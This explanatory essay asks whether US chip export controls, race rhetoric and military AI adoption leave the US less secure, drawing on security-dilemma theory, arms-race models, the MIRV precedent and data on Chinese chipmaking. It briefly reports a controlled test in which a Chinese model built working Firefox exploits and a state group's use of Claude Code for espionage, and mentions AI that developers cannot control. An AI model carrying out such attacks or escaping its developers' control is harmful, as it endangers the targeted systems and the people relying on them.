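# How US efforts to gain security from China in AI can leave the US less secure

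## What backfire means, and what the US has done

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, declared that it intends to win a race in artificial intelligence (AI), and brought AI into its armed forces. Officials in two administrations have justified these steps as protecting national security. Critics argue that some of them backfire, meaning they leave the US less secure than it would have been without them. Suppose the US bars sales of a chip to China to hold back Chinese military AI, and China responds by cutting off a metal that American missile factories need. The ban has backfired if the US loses more security from building fewer missiles than it gains from China's weaker AI.

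*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the chip controls raise the risk of a conflict between the US and China, including one over Taiwan. It also argues that they led China to retaliate with bans on critical minerals and that they stand in the way of any worldwide agreement on AI safety. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that agreed limits on AI would also endanger the US. They expect that China would sign the limits and cheat while American firms obeyed them, so the US would lose ground to a government that they say is planning an invasion of Taiwan. On their account, restraint can also leave the US less secure, so recommendations for it have to pass the same test as recommendations for a chip ban.

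### Telling backfire from cost and failure

Some criticisms of the controls describe expense or failure rather than backfire. An article in the Cairo Review puts the damage to chip companies, including Nvidia and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, at hundreds of billions of dollars, but controls can be expensive and still make the US more secure. The article also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls. This is evidence that the controls failed, which would leave the US about as secure as it would have been without them. A control that sets China back one year, when its designers hoped for five, still helps the US.

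A measure backfires if it leaves the US less secure than it would have been had the government never taken it. A measure fails if it leaves US security about the same, and disappoints if it improves security by less than its designers wanted. Financial effects count only where they later affect security. The Cairo Review article argues that they do, because chip firms that lose Chinese sales have less to spend on research. If American chips get worse as a result, and the US military depends on them, the harm to security counts against the measure.

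Nobody can observe S₀, because it describes what would have happened without the measure. Comparing the situation before the measure with the situation after it can mislead in either direction. For example, American AI might lead Chinese AI by 24 months when a control begins and by eight months three years later. The control could have either helped or hurt the US with those same observed leads. If China would have caught up by then without the control, the control has preserved eight months of lead. If the lead would have been twelve months, because Chinese firms would have kept buying American chips and never built up their own suppliers, the control has reduced the lead by four months.

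"Security" also needs taking apart, since it covers at least four things:

- the military balance, or how well the US would fare in a war;
- the chance that a war starts at all;
- dependence on foreign supplies that a rival could cut off;
- accidents with AI, in which systems malfunction or act in ways their developers did not intend.

A measure can improve one part of security and worsen another. A chip ban might tilt the military balance towards the US but also make war likelier, if Chinese leaders read it as preparation for an attack. This is an instance of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to become safer make another less safe. The parts of security have no common unit, so two people can agree about every effect of a ban and still disagree about whether it backfired. Some of the disagreement between critics and defenders is of this kind. The Cairo Review article gives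 most weight to war and accidents. Dodge and Hochberg care most about the military balance, and want the US to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", that is, better technology and the upper hand at every level of a conflict. Timing also matters, because a control could help for five years and hurt for the next ten.

### Why Washington treats chips as a military matter

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model. The model makes a prediction, a program measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. AI chips, the best known of which are Nvidia's, do thousands of these operations at once, and developers connect many thousands of chips together. This computing power is called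 compute. Developers also need compute for inference, which means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer with more compute can train bigger models, try more ideas and serve more users.

US officials regard compute as a military resource because the same chips and models serve civilian and military ends. A cluster that trains a chatbot can also simulate weapons or sift satellite images. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can write a legal brief and draft fraudulent messages for a phishing campaign. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the research group Epoch AI had the Chinese model GLM 5.3 attack the Firefox browser. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached users to identify the underlying flaws, then built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each.

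The Cairo Review's author rejects the military argument on the grounds that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. That may be true, but an army could still use civilian models. GLM 5.3, for example, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Dodge and Hochberg also describe an incident that weakens the case for relying on chip controls. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The group did not need Chinese compute because it used an American company's.

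Chips also appeal to regulators because they are easier to control than ideas or software. They are physical objects that officials can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML. This makes the chip supply a chokepoint, meaning a supply that one country or its allies dominate and can cut off to put pressure on others.

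The US uses export controls, which forbid selling or supplying listed goods, software or services abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It rates a chip mainly by "total processing performance", which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. BIS can review licence applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which in practice amounts to a ban.

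### The measures, from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. BIS's stated reason was that China was using such chips for advanced weapons, faster military decisions and surveillance of its population. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

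BIS extended the controls a year later. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the new version, which took effect in November 2023, changed the performance limits and added measures against circumvention. One of these measures requires a licence for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever in the world they take delivery. It remains in force, and Greenberg Traurig (2026) report that BIS restated it in May 2026. To impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and military AI, BIS added more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies to its lists in December 2024.

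The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accept security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before most of it applied, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

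The US reversed its policy on the H20 chip faster. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to fit within the earlier limits, and it is well suited to inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that buyers would put it into Chinese supercomputers. In July the government promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the US wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology.

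The same month, the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan. The White House argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the plan mentions China only twice, and they have a point, because it treats the race largely as an economic one.

In January 2026 the administration allowed limited sales of the H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000 on the bureau's measure of processing performance. By that measure, the H200 has more than six times the performance of the H20. Exporters must certify that shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of those to American customers,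 that the exports will not delay any American order, and that the sale complies with the limits on military users. The stated aim is to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

The newest measure, from November 2026, limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres in other countries. It should stop them from getting around the existing controls by renting computing power they are not allowed to buy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion rule, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

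The US military has also been adopting AI. The Defense Department drew up an AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, saying that AI would help it support its troops and keep a strategic advantage over adversaries. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first".

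These measures are based on different theories. The rules of 2022 to 2024 are based on denial, the idea that China is less dangerous with fewer chips. Lutnick's defence of the H20 sales is based on dependence, the idea that China is less dangerous when it buys American chips than when it learns to make its own. If restricting the H20 in April 2025 made the US safer, lifting the restriction in July probably made it less safe, and vice versa. So whether US policy has backfired has to be judged separately for each measure, rather than for the policy as a whole.

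### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American models lead Chinese ones, but by how much is disputed. On the index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's current record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

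The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure in the spring, when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. On its scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, the best American model it tested scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's scored 800, so the American model's odds were about twelve times better. DeepSeek's model cost less than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

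Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the distance between the top models "has closed almost completely". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance is around 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. A small percentage and a lag of many months can both be correct, because a test on which every good model scores above 90 cannot separate them. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek tied with the best American model at 96% on a university-run mathematics contest, but scored 32% against 71% on a set of hard hacking challenges.

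Hacking is also the skill with the clearest military use, and the US has kept its lead in it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a joint British and American study from July gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity.

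Epoch's index has put China an average of seven months behind the US in AI since 2023, and CAISI's test this spring put it about eight months behind. These systematic estimates are less dramatic than common accounts of how quickly China caught up while the controls were in force. DW (2026) describes a gap that fell from as much as five years to a few months, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had shrunk from two to three years to two or three months. Anyone who blames the controls for a Chinese surge, or credits them with preventing one, first has to specify which of these measurements they are trying to explain.

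The two industries also differ in structure. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese ones with competitive models, so China would still be competitive if one or two failed. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the Stanford report, the US leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and China leads in robots and in top research papers, with 41% of them. The widest difference is in compute. By Epoch's count, about 72% of the world's supply since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, says China still has to catch up in high-end chips, among other things. Chinese companies are working on this, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained without any Nvidia chips.

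## How a defensive move can provoke a rival

The security dilemma explains how a defensive measure can leave a country facing a more dangerous rival. John Herz, the political scientist who named it in 1950, argued that it arises because no government above states protects them, so each must acquire power for its own safety. Robert Jervis did the most to develop the idea, in a 1976 book on how governments misread each other and a 1978 article.

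*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but a state can rarely defend itself without alarming states that have no plans to attack it. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw it as a means of conquering Britain, yet he insisted that the British fleet posed no corresponding risk to Germany.

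The US and China can provoke each other even if neither wants a war. American and Chinese leaders cannot know each other's intentions, and neither can bind their successors. When one government strengthens itself or weakens its rival for defensive reasons, the rival cannot rule out that the move is preparation for an attack. Because a mistake could be fatal, the rival plans for the worst case and responds with its own build-up. The first government then takes that build-up as proof that it was right to worry.

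*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, records how differently people described the US chip controls of October 2022. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the US was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the controls were not meant to stifle Chinese modernisation. A semiconductor expert told the New York Times that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. Chinese leaders had to decide which description to base their plans on.

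Scharre (2021) draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser to argue, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that making a rival less secure can be useful, for example by deterring it from aggression. Any harm to the US comes from how the rival responds, not from its fear.

### How severe the dilemma is for AI

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell a posture meant for attack from one meant for defence. When attack is easier, a threatened state does best to strike early and cannot wait for clear evidence before it arms. When defence is easier, a state can restore its security by adding fewer arms than its rival did. Each addition is then smaller than the last, and the build-up levels off. If states can also tell the two postures apart, a peaceful state can buy fortifications without alarming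 its neighbours. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, partly because its leaders misjudged military technology. They expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Leaders' beliefs about a technology can therefore produce the dilemma even when those beliefs are wrong.

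Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensors inflict ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults, which helps the defender. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that advanced AI might instead help the attacker by neutralising an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a leakproof missile defence possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. But they add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

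Observers struggle to tell a rival's purpose from its AI. A missile silo is obviously military, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its work is civilian or military. Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military uses "dual-use distinguishability", and argues that the security dilemma gets worse as it falls. A peaceful state then has trouble proving that it is peaceful, and an aggressive one can easily pass off its military work as civilian. AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, especially for more general models, because they can move more easily from one task to another.

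Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles the US less than China's progress does. Kot argues that this is because governments consider how far a rival state can direct its private firms and how closely its civilian and military industries work together, as well as the technology itself. Since the 1990s the US had approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would significantly help its army, which required telling the two apart. Under Xi Jinping, China promoted "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between its civilian and military industries. American officials came to see the distinction as untenable and moved towards restrictions on the whole country. China's effort to strengthen itself had provoked American restrictions that Chinese leaders could in turn see as hostile.

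Kot studied one case and only American perceptions, and he stresses that distinguishability depends partly on the observer. He cites research which found that the US mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. By his indicators, a Chinese analyst would have reason to distrust American AI companies, four of which took Pentagon contracts in 2025. The chip controls are just as hard to classify, because they can be seen as a defensive move to protect American technology or an offensive one to damage another country's industry. AI belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where the security dilemma operates, but it is unsettled whether it belongs on the left or the right.

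### What a rival's reaction costs

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described arms races with a pair of equations, which Jervis says fit the years before the First World War well. In a simple version, each side's strength is a fraction of the other side's strength, plus an amount that it wants regardless. Suppose the fraction, or reaction rate, is 0.5 and the fixed amount is 10:

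- US level = 0.5 × China's level + 10
- China's level = 0.5 × US level + 10

Both sides settle at 20, because half of 20 plus 10 is 20. Suppose the US then raises its fixed amount from 10 to 20 of its own accord. It moves to 30, and China responds by moving to 25. The US then goes to 32.5 and China to 26.25. The steps keep shrinking until the US stands at 33.3 and China at 26.7. The US set out to gain 10 but ends up with a lead of 6.7 over a rival that is a third stronger than before.

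A higher reaction rate makes this trade-off much worse. At a rate of 0.9, with the same fixed amounts of 10, both sides start at 100. If the US adds 10 to its fixed amount, it ends at 152.6 and China at 147.4. The US leads by only 5.3, while China's level has risen by 47. At a rate of 1 or more, the build-up continues without limit.

In this model, the US ends up ahead however strongly China reacts, as long as the build-up eventually levels off. An American build-up can therefore backfire only if American security depends on China's strength as well as on the US lead. Suppose each point of lead adds one unit to US security and each point of Chinese strength subtracts w units. At a reaction rate of 0.5, the US gains 6.7 points of lead and China gains 6.7 points of strength, so the build-up backfires if w is greater than 1. At a rate of 0.9, the US gains 5.3 points of lead and China gains 47.4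 points of strength, so the build-up backfires if w is greater than about 0.11.

For some weapons, w is clearly above zero. A rival with 200 nuclear warheads can destroy more American cities than a rival with 20, however many warheads the US has. The same could be true of AI that finds ways into power grids, or that its developers cannot control. For forces that would mainly fight each other, relative strength matters more, so w is probably small.

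An export control works differently, because it aims to lower China's fixed amount. With the same reaction rate of 0.5, if a control cuts that amount from 10 to 5 and nothing else changes, China falls to 13.3 and the US can cut back to 16.7. But if the control also alarms Chinese leaders so much that they add 10 to the fixed amount, raising it to 15, China ends at 26.7 and the US at 23.3. The control has then backfired even if only the lead counts, because the US is behind.

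The equations help check an argument but cannot predict what China will do. The reaction rate is very hard to observe, because Chinese leaders may expand their AI industry for their own reasons. If they pay little attention to the US, the rate is close to zero and the US keeps nearly all of the 10 it adds.

### The missile that the US invented and the Soviet Union copied

In 1970 the US began deploying the first missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile aim each of several warheads at a different target. American planners wanted them largely to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs about five years later, and they suited it better because its missiles were bigger. The largest, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman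 III.

MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, made missile silos easier to attack. As Jervis notes, when each missile has one warhead, an attacker has to use up more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos, with two warheads aimed at each. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s with about 3,000 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the roughly 1,050 American silos and keep about a third in reserve. Jervis had warned in 1978 that if both sides relied on land-based missiles with MIRVs, they could recreate the doubly dangerous world, with strong incentives to strike first.

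Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser when the US deployed MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. But MIRVs backfired only if the Soviet Union would not have deployed them if the US hadn't. In arms talks in 1970, the US proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up, and neither accepted the other's proposal. Soviet designers may well have wanted MIRVs anyway, because their large missiles had room for several warheads. American missile submarines also stayed safe at sea, so the US never lost its ability to retaliate.

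The Soviet Union took about five years to follow the US with MIRVs, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. American planners who approve a new military use of AI should therefore consider early on how it would affect US security if China adopted it too.

### When firmness provokes and when it deters

In his 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two views of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, as Glaser (1997) summarises it in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, states that seek only security can end up competing and straining their relations. If China is such a state, US threats and build-ups make it more afraid and conflict more likely, so the US does better to reassure it. The usual example is the outbreak of war in 1914. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, so restraint makes conflict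 more likely and firmness makes it less likely. The usual example of this model is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

Jervis observes that Britain and France had concluded that skilful conciliation could have avoided the First World War, so they were wary of overreacting to German rearmament. He writes that both sides could easily have felt secure if Germany had been content with its borders. Because Germany was not content, conciliation did harm in the 1930s, although it would have helped in 1914.

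A government can't tell which model applies by looking at a rival's arms, since a frightened China and an expansionist China would both build up their forces. It also has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong. Jervis recalls the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. Those who expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive advantage reason like the supporters. They think misplaced trust would be fatal, so even a small chance that China is expansionist justifies firmness. Their argument is much weaker if a few months' lead would not be decisive.

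So the choice between the models depends mainly on Beijing's aims, and Taiwan makes these hard to classify as defensive or aggressive. Chinese leaders regard the island as their own territory and could see taking it as restoring the proper order, while the US and Taiwan would see it as conquest. Kot cites Rush Doshi, who argues that China has a long-term strategy to displace American influence in Asia. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, are clearly assuming the deterrence model when they write of a planned invasion. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* doubts that either country's intentions are defensive. If the US is seeking dominance, China's fear of it is justified, and reassuring words will not remove that fear.

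### What experiments in the two countries found

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments on the public in the US and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They tested whether people perceive threats as security dilemma theory predicts, and whether reminding them of four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma would calm them: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the other side's own sense of threat. None of these reminders easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

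Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, tested a more direct remedy, again in both countries. They encouraged people to look at the situation from the other side's point of view. This could harden attitudes as well as soften them, depending on what people already believed. For example, someone who tries to think like a Chinese leader, and concludes that this leader would accept almost any loss to gain Taiwan, will be more worried than before.

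*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyses perspective-taking experiments from the two countries and finds somewhat more hopeful results. Taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation, although little of this effect came from changing how people saw the security dilemma. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, and more strongly among people who thought the other side was hostile.

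A lead in AI may not make the US feel safer either. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that people who feel their state is powerful perceive more threats and rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. Its evidence comes from experiments in the US and China and from the language of American foreign-policy elites during the Cold War. If officials react the same way, an American lead in AI could make Washington more suspicious of China, and China could become more fearful as it grows stronger.

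Most of this evidence concerns ordinary citizens, who do not set policy. Leaders know more and have advisers, but advisers may not help. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when given new information. These studies make it plausible that Americans and Chinese would misread each other's defensive moves. They also suggest that explaining the security dilemma to people may not prevent such misreadings.

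### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

An American race towards superintelligence can provoke the Chinese government into starting its own only if it isn't already racing, and most public evidence suggests it isn't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The plan is about spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state programme would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into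 OpenAI.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. They also argue that if China were racing regardless of the consequences, it would not have discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips.

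Each of these signs has another possible explanation. Chinese laboratories may spend less because they lack chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for them under those constraints, so their strategy might change if chips became plentiful. The security assessments apply to services offered to the public, so a laboratory could still train a more powerful model in private. A government that turns down foreign chips to build up its own suppliers may be preparing for a longer race.

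There is also direct evidence of China's ambition. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but their judgement covers only its public statements and behaviour. A secret programme might leave few traces, although one that needed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would be hard to hide.

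American claims that China is sprinting toward AGI deserve at least as much suspicion, because the people who make them often benefit from them. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

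The evidence best fits the view that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and use it throughout its economy and army, but has not begun a crash programme to build superintelligence. This favours the spiral model only in suggesting that the US could still start a race that China is not yet running. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join if belief in a race takes hold. That would be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The evidence does little to settle the wider argument, because a government can plan to take Taiwan without any interest in superintelligence.

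### How China has answered American products and statements

The clearest example of action and reaction in AI began with ChatGPT, a consumer chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that the chatbot's success made China fear both falling behind in technology and that generative AI would threaten the official ideology and the regime itself. China responded by regulating such systems at home while advancing its own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the US. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that President Trump had been right to revoke the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

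Restraint in Washington would not have prevented this apparent spiral, because no official decided to release ChatGPT for the sake of national security. Part of the Chinese fear was about what a chatbot might tell Chinese citizens, and an American promise never to attack China would not have eased that.

There is less evidence about how China reacts to American statements. The White House's 2025 action plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, and it came out as experts were gathering in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. The remark suggests that American language could change Chinese policy by weakening the people in Beijing who favour caution, but one remark cannot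 show that it has done so.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race and prefers to call the competition a security dilemma. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rival states at once. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the US spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

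His figures are old, and spending has grown since. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request, counted more narrowly, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year, well above Wallace's threshold, but Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and $1.8 billion is still a tiny part of the US military budget.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to count. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the biggest AI and cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026, roughly the size of the entire defence budget Scharre used. Scharre leaves out private investment because most of it does not go into weapons. That is reasonable for an American analyst, but a Chinese planner who cannot tell civilian from military AI, the situation Kot describes, may well count some of it.

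*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. Kot still uses the term, as an imperfect metaphor for rivalry driven by mutual fear. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, calls the US-China contest mainly a "latent" arms race, a race for chips, computing power, talent and other things that weapons depend on. It links latent arms races to war more closely than it links races over the weapons themselves. It also argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to bring one about.

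Scharre describes how two armed forces could each hand more decisions to machines just because the other's machines react faster than people can. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked what the US would do if a competitor's autonomous weapons made decisions, even bad ones, faster than American forces. If both sides responded by automating, neither would gain a speed advantage, and both would find it harder to stop a war once it started.

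## How denying China chips and scientists can strengthen it

A ban on selling chips to China deprives Chinese companies of chips they want to buy, but it also protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. Critics of the controls argue that the second effect will eventually outweigh the first, and that the US will face a stronger Chinese chip industry than it would have under open trade.

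Suppose Chinese AI developers buy 90 units of compute a year from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips. The US then restricts sales, and the developers can get only 20 units from Nvidia, some under licence and some from smugglers. They turn to Huawei, which triples its output to 30. Huawei spends the extra revenue on research, and the factories that make its chips improve with practice, because engineers learn to make chips largely by finding out why the last batch failed. Chinese officials, alarmed by the restrictions, add subsidies. Nvidia loses the revenue from 70 units. The US also loses leverage, because it can now threaten to cut off only 20 units a year instead of 90.

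In this example, Huawei's output has tripled, but China's total compute has halved, from 100 units to 50. Critics of the control tend to cite Huawei's growth, while defenders cite the drop in total compute. The control backfires if the US loses more security than it gained from the shortage, either because Chinese chipmaking later lifts China's compute well above what open trade would have given it or because the US has lost sales and leverage.

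### Buyers, money and factories

The US has never fully cut off China's supply of American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in other countries. Both routes eased the shortage and gave buyers less reason to switch to Huawei, so the record since 2022 shows only the effects of controls that were often evaded. Tighter controls might hold China back more, but they might also push its chip industry harder to replace American chips.

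Chinese companies used to avoid Chinese components. In 2018 a state newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, ran a series on 35 critical technologies that China had to import. According to *Summary of Chokepoints*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the series partly blamed Chinese companies for preferring trusted foreign suppliers to untested or inferior domestic ones. Without customers, domestic suppliers could not improve enough to win any. A foreign ban can break that cycle. The US restricted supplies to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018 and to Huawei in 2019. The think tank CSIS calls these controls a landmark for China's national security officials.

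Beijing has since made some of the switching compulsory. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that the government told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. It also told chip factories to buy half their tools from domestic suppliers. These orders guarantee Chinese suppliers a market even if their products are uncompetitive. Beijing could have issued the orders without American controls, but the controls made them easier to justify.

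China's state funding for chips has grown too. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technology companies' growth, lists national chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The latest fund, worth about $47.5 billion, is as large as the first two together. This growth fits the critics' account, but the second fund was already 47% larger than the first before the broad controls of 2022, so those controls can explain only part of it.

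China's spending on chipmaking machines doesn't clearly show the effect of the controls either. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, Chinese purchases more than doubled in the two years before the broad controls, from about $13 billion in 2019 to $30 billion in 2021. They dipped to $28 billion in 2022, then rose by about 75% in the two years after the controls, reaching nearly $50 billion in 2024, more than 40% of the world total. These growth rates are hard to compare because 2021 was a boom year for chipmakers everywhere, and some of the later buying was to stockpile foreign machines before the next ban.

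All this spending has produced a working but small AI chip industry. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. After American restrictions ended that arrangement, Huawei moved production to SMIC, the leading contract chipmaker in mainland China, and by 2022 Huawei had a slightly better version. ITIF reported in 2025 that analysts expected the next Ascend chips to match Nvidia's 2022 H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost. They were too optimistic, as even the newer Ascend 950PR lags the H100, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank that supports the controls. It also notes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Bresnick puts Huawei's 2026 output of its newest AI chips at 750,000, with a combined computing capacity of less than 1% of what its American competitors produce.

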